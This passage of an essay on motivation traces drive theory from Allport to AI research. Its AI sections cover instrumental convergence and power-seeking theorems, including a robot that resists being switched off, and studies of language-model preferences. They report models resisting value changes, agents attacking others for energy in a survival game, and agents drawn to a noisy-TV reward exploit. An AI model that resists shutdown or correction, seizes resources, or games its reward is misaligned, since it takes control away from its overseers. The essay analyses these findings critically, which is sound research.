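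Allport accepted that every adult purpose has a history going back to infancy, but he called the remaining bond "historical, not functional", much as a tree grows from a seed but no longer lives off it. Whether drives are the source of all goals therefore depends on whether "source" means what a goal grew out of or what sustains it now. Hunger may have been the origin of the banker's love of the sea, but satisfying his hunger will not remove that love.

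Some of Allport's evidence came from animals. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept performing it when they were full. In another experiment, W. C. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month later, he examined the ears under a microscope and found no irritation, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than other rats did.

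These results are less convincing than the example of the banker, because a habit need not be a goal. A rat that scratches a clean ear may not be trying to achieve anything. The banker would adapt to his circumstances, perhaps by buying a boat or moving to the coast, which is good evidence that the sea is his goal. But his case is an anecdote. A follower of Hull could say that the sea still rewards him, perhaps by reminding him of old friends, and Allport had no experiment to rule this out.

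McDougall had already raised a harder objection to an earlier version of the theory. If practice can turn a means into an end, the skills people practise most should become their strongest motives, yet hardly anyone has a strong desire to get dressed for its own sake. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while it is incomplete. Toddlers walk for the sake of walking and learner drivers are keen to drive, but the keenness fades as the skill becomes automatic. Science, art and love can motivate people for a lifetime because they are never complete.

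This answers McDougall, but it brings back something inborn. If people persist with whatever they have not completed, they presumably have a general tendency to complete things, and Allport did not explain how anyone could learn it. He cited experiments in which people returned to interrupted tasks despite opposition and remembered them better than finished ones. Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the difference in memory, though people do tend to return to interrupted tasks. Because this tendency does not determine what a person will start, it could support any number of goals that heredity never specified.

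### Effectance

Allport's examples begin with a practical motive, such as earning wages, but Harlow's monkeys worked at a latch for ten hours without reward and had no obvious practical motive to begin with. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White argued in "Motivation Reconsidered" that exploring, handling and playing with things have enough in common to share an explanation. He thought that animals and children have a motive to affect their surroundings. He called this motive *effectance*, and over time it gives them *competence*, the ability to deal with those surroundings effectively.

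A baby who discovers that kicking makes a rattle swing may kick it again, harder or with the other foot. She lacked nothing before she started, and no single swing satisfies her as a meal satisfies hunger. White thought effectance mostly motivates behavior when hunger, pain and fear do not. Such play brings no immediate benefit to the body, but a child who has played with many objects will know more about them when she needs to use one.

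White's theory contradicts Hull's, because effectance does not come from a bodily deficit, but it fits Sutherland's view quite well. White regarded effectance as part of an animal's inherited nature, so the motive is still built in, although heredity does not determine whether it is directed at a rattle, a latch or a piano.

### Agents that seek surprise

Programmers who want a curious machine have to decide exactly what to reward. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, without rewarding them for playing well. Each agent had a component that predicted what would happen next, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error. A new part of a game brought large rewards until the agent could predict it, and then the agent had to look elsewhere for more.

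Many of these agents became fairly good at the games, because a player usually has to make progress to see anything new. They also learned to avoid dying, although nobody had rewarded them for staying alive. Dying sends the player back to the start, which an experienced agent can predict almost perfectly, so the agents earned less reward when they died. When two such agents played Pong against each other, they kept the ball in play instead of trying to win, and the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

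Burda and colleagues also demonstrated a well-known weakness of this reward. They put a television in a maze and let agents change the channel to a random picture. The agents could never learn to predict the next picture, so they kept getting reward from the television and took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze.

For example, an agent's prediction error in a new corridor might be 5 on the first visit, then 3, 1 and 0, while its error in front of a television is always 4. An agent rewarded for the size of its error should leave the corridor after one visit and watch television forever. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a fall in error instead. The agent would then receive 2, 2 and 1 over its next three visits to the corridor, and nothing for watching television.

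A fall in error is hard to measure in a complicated environment, so researchers have looked for other solutions. Later in 2018 Burda and other colleagues had an agent predict how a fixed, randomly built network would respond to each picture the agent saw. Each picture has only one right answer, so the reward for a picture disappears once the agent has learned that answer. The agent beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are so rare that most earlier agents had scored almost nothing. But a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the agent watching. Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), tried to separate events that nobody could have predicted from those an agent could still learn to predict, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Researchers have also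 begun to give language models bonuses for exploring as they learn to solve mathematical problems.

Artificial agents whose curiosity is driven by prediction error can help researchers decide whether curiosity is one more built-in drive. Unlike the theorists who proposed a "drive to manipulate", a programmer can measure an agent's prediction error before it acts, and so predict where it will go.

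Such agents still have a built-in rule. Unlike hunger, it has no set point and protects no bodily quantity, and it contains nothing about corridors or latches. Whether it counts as a drive depends partly on how the word is defined. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* argues that motivation is not a single inner cause, and that people infer it from regularities in what they experience and do. Burda's agents illustrate the point, because they contain a predictor, an error and a learning rule, but no separate part that is their curiosity.

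### Motives without an expected reward

An agent that seeks surprise still seeks a reward. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, the British philosopher and AI researcher Sloman (2009) questioned whether every motive has to aim at reward. He compared some motives to reflexes, such as blinking when an insect flies at one's eye, which people do without expecting to gain anything. Sloman thought an event could trigger a new goal just as directly, because of how an animal's mind is built.

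A kitten might see a string move and at once acquire the goal of catching it, without having to expect pleasure from the string or compare it with other amusements. Evolution could have favoured such kittens because those that chased strings later caught more mice. That would explain why the mechanism exists, but the kitten would not need to know about the mice or receive any reward in their place.

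A motive of this kind is easy to program. A robot could have a rule that adds the goal of opening any closed door it sees, and a planner that works out how. An economist who watched the robot could give open doors a high utility, but the program would contain no such number.

It is much harder to tell whether a real animal works like this, because it may enjoy what it does. One test is whether the animal keeps going when the activity never leads to a reward. An animal that opens doors because it expects something good behind them should eventually give up if every room is empty, but a triggered motive could persist. Harlow's monkeys did persist, though they may have liked opening latches. If Sloman is right, an animal can have goals without a deficit or an expected reward, but something must still build in the trigger or allow the animal to learn it.

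### The robot that fetches coffee

A goal can also come from another goal by reasoning. Someone who wants to drive to work has to find her car keys, although she has no interest in keys for their own sake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives self-preservation as the most obvious example for machines and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

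Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, which is worth 10 to it, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it could prevent the switch-off, it would be sure of 10, so prevention is worth up to 3. If prevention takes time and effort worth 1, the robot gains 2, but if it takes 4, the robot should leave the switch alone. In general, prevention is worth at most the value of the task multiplied by the chance of an interruption.

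The robot's calculation does not include a survival drive, and the robot would not behave like an animal that has one. It has no reason to resist being switched off after it delivers the coffee, or before then if another robot is certain to deliver it instead. If it could deliver the coffee only by destroying itself, it would do so.

The result also changes if the robot has other goals. A robot that counts disobedience as a loss of 5 should leave the switch alone, because disobeying would gain it only 3. The reason for switching it off also matters. Perhaps in the 30 per cent of cases the owner has noticed that the coffee would make her ill, and the robot would value delivering it then at −20. Always delivering the coffee would then have an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, compared with 7 for letting her use the switch. For a similar reason, Russell has argued that robots should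 be uncertain about what people want.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to almost any goal. He argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers prevent it. Bostrom developed the idea into *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives both men's lists of these goals, which largely overlap. Omohundro's title is misleading if a drive is an internal state like thirst. His "drives" are instrumental goals, which an agent would have no reason to pursue once it stopped finding them useful.

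An instrumental goal does not need its own drive, but it must serve another goal. Instrumental reasoning can therefore add to an agent's goals only if the agent already has one.

### What the theorems assume

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed the idea mathematically in their 2021 paper "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". They measured power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. An agent with more options usually has more power in this sense.

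A simple version of their result involves a machine that can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose one of three other final states. We assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states, which can be done in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. A machine that always chooses the highest reward will therefore stay on in 18 of the 24 cases, although none of these reward functions includes a bonus for staying on.

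Turner's theorems cover much more complicated situations but depend on similar conditions. The agent has to choose perfectly, and in the most general results it has to care enough about the distant future that where it ends up matters more than what happens on the way. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, so that the larger set of options contains a match for everything in the smaller one. The theorems count reward functions but don't show which ones a developer is likely to use. A developer who wants a machine to accept shutdown can choose one of the six.

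Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence establish too little, because an agent may not pursue power even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to go further and show that many agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity.

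Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would have goals as crude as the coffee robot's. He asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could consider things its instructions had left out, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act.

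In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. A set of desires assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. Whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each of them. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources or improving her mind would delay the milk.

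This assumption gives no special reason to expect self-preservation. We know the coffee robot wants coffee, so we know it has a reason to stay on. Sia might just as easily want a world in which somebody has switched her off. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, but does find that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more choices later.

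The bias towards later choices resembles Turner's result, but an agent can survive without having choices to make. It might last for centuries in a locked cupboard with nothing to decide. Gallow's argument also assumes that desires are random, which Gallow accepts only for the sake of argument. Developers train systems to do particular things, and a system trained to finish long tasks will probably resemble the coffee robot more than Sia. Such a system may well have a reason to avoid interruption, but how strong that reason is depends on the task, the risk and the system's other goals.

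Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational. While a robot that wants coffee still has that goal, it has not failed to take any step that coffee requires, and once it wants tea instead, it no longer has a goal that requires coffee. The argument is weakest at the moment of switching, because the robot still wants coffee then and so, like Häggström's paperclip-making AI, has a reason to reject the change.

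Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's also depend on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, which is somewhat unclear. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely, but that depends on which alternative it is compared with. If a robot fetching coffee guards its off switch, it raises its chance of success from 70 to 100 per cent compared with doing nothing, but guarding the switch adds nothing if the robot could have arrived before anyone reached the switch.

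### Consistent choices in language models

Instrumental reasoning needs a goal to start from, so it matters whether training can give a system goals that nobody chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and repeated each question with the order reversed.

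If a model prefers a parrot to a kayak and a kayak to a bicycle, it should also prefer a parrot to a bicycle. A model that chose at random would break this rule in a quarter of all trios of options, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models broke it in fewer than 1 per cent of trios.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They assumed that the value of an outcome varies around an average, μ, with a standard deviation, σ. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

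Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If a parrot averages 2 and a kayak averages 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the result in the brackets is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The model should choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time. This kind of formula fitted larger models' choices better. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

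Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, but more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which led Mazeika and colleagues to suspect that the preferences come from text that different developers all use to train their models.

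### Choices that change with the question

Averaging over the two orders can hide how a model chose. A model that always picks option A will choose each outcome half the time, so the method will record indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about some of Anthropic's models. It also reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted eight models' probability of choosing a given option by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six of each model's answers. Some differences between models remained after translation.

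*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a choice is not a preference if it changes when the options are reordered or relabelled from a and b to x and y. In tests of 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term benefits, relabelling had almost no effect on most models for some time spans. Several models were less stable for other time spans, and in some cases fewer than 10 per cent of answers stayed the same when the options were reordered.

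*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a different interpretation, that one model may contain several rankings. Imagine a model that uses each of these three a third of the time:

- tea, coffee, milk
- coffee, milk, tea
- milk, tea, coffee

A model might follow one of three rankings at random, using each equally often: tea, coffee, milk; coffee, milk, tea; or milk, tea, coffee. It would then choose tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea, each two thirds of the time. Its overall choices would be circular, although each ranking is consistent. If models work like this, instability does not show that they have no preferences, but it does make it misleading to talk about a model's single set of goals.

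### Rankings that do not motivate

A stable ranking may still have no effect on anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently. The fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other.

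A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which was which.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

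The models could evidently write better or worse, but they did not write better to bring about outcomes they preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no measurable effect. They resemble the patients with auto-activation deficit, whose skin responded to larger prizes but who did not squeeze any harder for them. A model might also have ignored the prize because it did not believe in the sponsor, but it would then be odd that harmful causes made a difference. Perhaps developers had trained the models to avoid helping with harm, whoever the sponsor was. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time.

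Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then do, or at least begin, the ones they chose. A model might choose between converting 20 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius and converting 40. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work like this than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of work involved the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

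The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. They preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and nearly all of them liked "leisure" questions best. The researchers had written these questions to draw out the mostly contemplative text that models produce when they can write about anything. The models may therefore have chosen them only because they suit the models' usual style.

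As in Mazeika's study, more capable models made fewer circular choices. But when Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly tended to pick the first or second option, this trend was no longer clear for professional tasks, though it remained for questions. Their results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because a preference can affect which task a model picks without making it work harder for a prize.

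### Agents that can run out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, came closer to testing for a survival drive. They had language models control agents on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and finding an energy source gave 50. The instructions did not tell the agents to survive. They did say that an agent would die if it ran out of energy, and that it could share energy with other agents or kill them and take theirs.

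In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Agents running on GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, while those running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared their energy in 83.3 per cent. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. The published averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, so the number of attacks probably fell from five to one.

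In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told the agents to collect treasure to the north. When the way was safe, GPT-4o's agents always complied, but when they had to cross poison that would soon kill them, only a third did. The researchers concluded that self-preservation had overridden the task. But an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had little reason to walk into the poison, because it could not collect the treasure if it died on the way. Even agents of the models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did when the way was safe, presumably because the poison killed them.

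Masumori and Ikegami think that models absorb ways of reasoning about survival from human writing. This is plausible, and their instructions would have encouraged the models to reason in these ways. The researchers used the words "die" and "kill", gave each agent a list of its descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". They got similar results when they changed "attack and kill" to "attack", but the rest of the story still resembled many that people have written about starvation.

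### An echo or a goal

A goal that a model learned from human stories, such as avoiding death, can still be the model's own. The banker's love of the sea began with a need for wages, but it is still his. Allport's slogan, "whatever drives, drives now", applies to language models too. A model has a goal of its own if the goal organises its behaviour across different situations and the model finds another way to reach it when the first one fails. Behaviour that only echoes human drives should depend much more on whether the situation resembles the stories it came from.

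GPT-4o's attacks look like an echo, because a single sentence about a game stopped most of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without that sentence, so its behaviour was more like a goal, although three attacks out of six is weak evidence. The goal may also have been instrumental, since an agent needs energy to pursue any goal on the grid and so has a reason to take some even if survival is not a goal in itself.

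The aversion to tedious work is a better candidate for a stable preference, because it appeared in several kinds of task and affected what the models did. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained it deliberately, since many customers want AI systems for such work. The models may have learned it from the many written complaints about boring jobs, but the researchers could not compare them with earlier versions that had only learned to predict text. If they did learn it that way, a model can acquire people's dislike of dull work without having a body that gets tired.

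## Whether a machine can need anything

Some critics would deny that a language model has goals of its own even if it avoided dull work in every test. They argue that only a being with needs can have goals, and that a machine needs nothing because nothing can be good or bad for it. Sutherland's claim was about drives, not needs, so he and these critics could both be right.

### Needing a suit and needing food

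The British philosopher David Wiggins imagined a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. A friend might answer that he doesn't need the £200, because he doesn't need the suit. The man would then have to show that his life would be blighted without the suit. Naming a purpose, such as looking smart at a wedding, would not help.

A *relative need* depends on an aim, while an *absolute need* does not depend on anyone's aims. On Wiggins's definition, a person absolutely needs something if, as things actually are, she will be harmed unless she has it.

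McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, warns against treating a biological need as relative to the aim of avoiding harm. A man on hunger strike may not be trying to stay healthy, but he still needs food, and his protest makes sense only because he knows this. Many organisms have no aims. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1958 that saying an organism needs a certain environment means that it won't flourish without that environment. Whether we want the organism to flourish affects only what we do about its need.

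McLeod divides absolute needs according to what happens if they go unmet. An organism dies without the things it needs to exist, is harmed without the things it needs for its welfare, and may need still more to flourish. He thinks claims about survival are purely factual, while claims about flourishing depend partly on values. In *Knowledge of Need* he also distinguishes the vital needs people have as living things from the *agency needs* they have as beings who deliberate and choose.

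Machines might have agency needs. If a computer really deliberates, it can't do so without electricity, so it seems to have an agency need for electricity even though it isn't alive. A critic could reply that a machine without needs cannot really deliberate, but this assumes what the critic was supposed to prove.

### Walter's tortoises

McLeod calls needs that depend on another being's aims "proxy" needs. A car needs petrol only because somebody wants to drive it, and a museum that only displays the car may prefer to keep the tank empty. A houseplant's need for light is different because it doesn't depend on anybody wanting the plant to live.

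A robot that recharges itself is harder to classify. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. They ran on batteries and steered by light. With a full battery they turned away from bright light, but as the battery ran down they began to approach the bright lamp in their hutch, where they could recharge.

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who taught at Sussex as Sutherland did, used the tortoises to distinguish three meanings of *metabolism*. In the weakest sense, anything that depends on energy to exist has a metabolism, including a virtual creature that disappears when someone unplugs the computer. In a stronger sense, a creature must have its own supply of energy and use it to act. Elmer and Elsie met this condition. In the strongest sense, the one biologists use,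 a creature must also use matter and energy to build and maintain its own body. The tortoises did not meet this condition, because Walter built their bodies and they could not repair themselves.

A robot tortoise with a flat battery stops moving, but its shell and wheels remain, and it will work again if someone charges it a year later. This alone doesn't rule out its being alive, because a frozen spore may also stop all its chemistry and start again, and Boden would not call the spore dead. But living processes produced the spore's body, and the spore has to maintain that body once it thaws, whereas the tortoise never uses its charge to make new parts for itself, even when its battery is full.

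The tortoises therefore had something close to a drive, since a low battery changed their behaviour until they had recharged, but they had no absolute need for electricity. A child who is short of vitamin D has an absolute need for it but no drive to get it.

### The argument from life

Critics who deny that machines have needs usually start from this difference between organisms and machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

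1. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it will cease to exist.
2. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, whatever anyone wants.
3. A computer can go on existing without doing anything.
4. Nothing is therefore good or bad for the computer itself.
5. Nothing therefore matters to it.

The main versions differ over what a machine lacks as a result. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that it lacks goals. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, had described a torpedo that steers towards its target as having a purpose. Jonas replied in the 1950s that the torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one. He argued that a machine exists whether or not it is running, but "the organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence" (quoted in Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, 2025).

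The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo applied Jonas's argument to robots. In 2000 he had simulated robots that moved towards a light, then swapped the inputs from their left and right sensors. At first the robots went the wrong way. But whenever the activity of an artificial neuron left a set range, its connections began to change, and in time many of the robots approached the light again. In 2003 he argued that robots still had no goals of their own, because their designers decided what counted as success. He suggested that a machine might have something at stake if its patterns of behaviour had to sustain themselves, as habits do.

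The American philosopher John Haugeland thought machines lack understanding. In 1979 he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To follow an ordinary story, a reader may have to grasp why a character feels guilty or foolish, and Haugeland thought only a being that cares who it is could grasp this. His argument relies much less on biology than Jonas's, since a being could presumably care who it is without having to rebuild its own cells.

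Boden's later argument was mainly about feeling. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* (2018), she said that computers can't care, because people's caring is based on their needs and people accept goals only in relation to those needs. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as writing that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". She put "goals" in quotation marks, so she may also have doubted that they were goals at all.

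Boden, in *Robot says*, compares AI systems to John Marcher, a character in a Henry James story who learns too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. The comparison is awkward for her argument because Marcher had ordinary human needs and still cared about no one. Having needs is therefore not enough to make a being care about others.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, argues that machines probably lack consciousness. A living cell, unlike a car factory, continually makes its own parts and the boundary around them. He cites research suggesting that some neurons fire partly to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. He thinks it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is. Simulating a brain might not produce consciousness either, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet.

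Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), admits he has no conclusive argument that life is necessary for consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, a machine could have them. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and expresses doubt that anyone can convincingly limit what a conscious system could be made of.

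### From needing to caring

The argument's last step is its weakest. A houseplant needs light, but hardly anyone thinks it minds being in the dark. Needing something is therefore not enough to make it matter to the being that needs it. If feeling is also required, then feeling separates people from machines, and showing that a machine has no needs would not show that it has no feelings.

It isn't clear that caring requires needs either. Suppose a woman could no longer die or be injured, and no longer had to eat. She would have no survival needs, but she would probably still want her daughter to be happy. A critic could say that she learned to care while she was mortal, but as with Allport's banker, that would explain only how her love began.

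The earlier steps are more convincing for today's machines. A language model is mostly a large set of numbers, which can be stored unchanged on a disk for years. If a robot loses power on its way to fetch coffee, this is bad for the task, but it is hard to say why it would be bad for the robot. But the robot can still have the goal of fetching coffee. The argument shows at most that a machine has no stake in its own survival, and a person can also pursue a goal, such as saving a stranger, without benefiting from it.

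Jonas and Di Paolo could reply that the robot's goal belongs to its designers. But a rat's desire for salt comes from evolution and is still the rat's own, so a goal that comes from a designer could also belong to the machine.

### Robots that could be hurt

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) accepts much of the argument from life but treats it as an engineering problem. Man and Damasio note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask "whose goals?" They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its overriding goal. They propose giving machines something like homeostasis, so that a machine has to keep its internal state within safe limits.

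A small cut does little harm to a metal robot. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that Man and Damasio want to use soft materials with sensors inside them, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and begin to repair it. The robot would also learn to connect events around it with changes in its own condition. Man and Damasio think such a machine could develop an equivalent of feelings, and that its basic goals would be "organically discovered" rather than designed. This is only partly true, because its designers would still have given it the goal of self-preservation, though it might discover for itself that it should avoid sharp corners.

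Whether this robot would have needs or only imitate them depends on what counts as harm. An engine without oil seizes up whether or not anyone wants to drive, and a candle flame goes out without oxygen. Few people would say that either has an absolute need, so stopping without a certain supply can't be enough to establish one. An organism differs in that its activity makes and maintains the parts that carry out that activity.

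By that standard, a soft robot would be a borderline case. It might mend its skin, but people would still make its motors and probably supply its electricity. A robot that gathered its own materials, made all its own parts and fell apart if it stopped doing so would have needs in much the same sense as a plant does. Nobody has built one, but the argument from life doesn't rule it out. Boden allowed that a future robot with its own biochemistry might really be alive, even if that chemistry were very different from ours.

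A creature in a computer game is a clearer case of imitation. Boden describes the norns in *Creatures*, a 1990s game whose virtual animals have 255 different "chemicals" and can get hungry, learn and die. The program models how the body uses glucose, but contains no actual glucose. A norn's hunger can still change its behaviour, so it has something like a drive, although it has no body that could starve.

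### A network that eats digits

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a very simple version of the 2019 proposal on a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network's *learning rate* sets how much it changes after each example. If the rate is too low, the network adapts slowly, and if it is too high, the network may keep overcorrecting for its latest mistake.

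The researchers let the digits affect the network's own learning rate. Digits 0 to 4 lowered it and digits 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the digit in front of it or reject it. To decide, it tested two copies of itself on the images it had just seen, one with the changed learning rate and one with the current rate. It ingested the digit only if the change made it more accurate. The rate started at 0.005 and moved by 0.0005 at a time, so ten steps down would have stopped the network from learning.

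Then they kept changing the right answers. In one swap, the right answer for every picture of a 0 became "nine" and for every picture of a 9 became "zero", which also reversed each picture's effect on the learning rate. They compared this network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose learning rate changed at random, and ran each network 20 times.

| Label swaps per pass through the data | Result |
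|---|---|
| None | The network with a fixed rate was the most accurate |
| Up to about 10 | The self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate than the fixed one |
| 500, or one every 100 images | The fixed network fell almost to chance, which is 10 per cent for ten digits, while the self-regulating one kept improving |

The pattern was similar with pictures of clothing. When the researchers alternated calm periods with periods of rapid change, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly when change was rapid but did not lower it much afterwards. It had the best average accuracy, though the high learning rate may have made it less accurate in the calm periods that followed.

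Man and colleagues attribute these results to vulnerability, because a network that misclassifies a digit may also wrongly predict how the digit will affect it. But their pseudocode, the outline of the program, contains no penalty for this mistake. The learning rate changes according to the digit the network predicts, not the actual digit. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the rate increases as it would for an 8, but only if the network's test showed that an increase would help.

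The network may therefore have done well simply because it tested changes to its learning rate and kept the ones that worked. A fairer comparison would include a network that did the same tests without digits to eat. The researchers also did not compare their network with one trained using Adam, a common method that adjusts the size of each change as a network learns. Their experiment shows that a network can benefit from regulating itself in a changing world, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from having a need.

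### What a need adds to a goal

An experiment that would show such a benefit is hard to design, because a need affects behaviour only if something detects it. A pilot whose cabin slowly loses pressure may become dangerously short of oxygen and still feel fine, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide building up. The pilot urgently needs oxygen, but that need alone does not make the pilot put on a mask. An alarm might, and so might a drive that responded to low oxygen.

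Di Paolo made a similar point in 2005. He argued that producing itself only determines whether an organism is alive or dead. To act well, the organism must also be able to tell when it is heading towards its limits and change course.

A robot could seek power without needing anything. One with the goal of keeping its battery above 20 per cent will look for a socket at the same moment as one that would fall apart without power, if both use the same sensor and program. Someone watching could not tell which one needed the power. A reader commenting on Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018) argued that a robot vacuum cleaner's search for a power outlet is exactly analogous to hunger. Another replied that it wants power no more than a lamp wants to shine when someone switches it on. The first reader was right that a low battery can work much as hunger does, but the vacuum cleaner will not starve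 if it never finds the outlet.

Needs partly explain why animals have the drives they do. Animals that failed to drink when short of water left fewer descendants, so thirst became common. A need can also explain the behaviour of someone who knows she has it, as with the hunger striker. But in both cases a drive, belief or goal produces the behaviour, and a machine could have something with the same function without having the need.

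### Whether this contradicts Sutherland

Sutherland claimed only that a system could behave intelligently without the survival drives, and most of these critics could agree. Seth is the most explicit. He uses Legg and Hutter's definition and treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does. He thinks that a good enough simulation of an intelligent process may itself count as intelligent, although some forms of biological intelligence may be impossible to simulate. Boden wrote that all-powerful AI is not held back by a lack of "smarts". Jonas's example of a torpedo is also compatible with Sutherland's claim, since the torpedo can hit a ship whether or not it has a purpose.

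Boden also concluded that robots won't take over because they won't want to. Harvey (2024) argues that people have so far built AI systems as tools with no motivations of their own, so any risk of robots taking over may be entirely the fault of the humans who use them. Like LeCun and Zador's argument, this does not account for the harm a machine could do while pursuing an ordinary goal. Conscious Entities gives the example of a self-driving car that avoids collisions by forcing everyone else off the road, which it could do without caring about the other drivers or itself.

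Haugeland comes closer to contradicting Sutherland, because following a story seems to be part of intelligent behaviour. But a language model can explain why a character is ashamed and predict what she might do about it, so Haugeland was wrong if he meant that a machine could never do this. If he meant that the machine would still not really understand the story, he may have been right, but that would not contradict Sutherland's view about behaviour.

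Man and Damasio disagree with Sutherland more directly. They regard advanced thinking as an outgrowth of the effort to stay alive, and expect machines to need something similar to develop general intelligence. This may be a good account of how animals became intelligent, but it is less convincing about machines, because language models can already write programs and prove theorems without a body to protect. It may still be true of a robot that has to work alone for years where nobody can repair it, because if it ignored damage, it would soon be unable to do anything else.

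## Building drives into artificial systems

Man and Damasio wanted robots that would look after themselves, whereas most researchers who now propose building drives into AI want machines that will look after people. If Sutherland was right that an intelligent system could lack animal drives, a designer can replace thirst and the fear of death with other drives. But good drives are surprisingly hard to choose, even for a simulated animal that only has to eat and drink.

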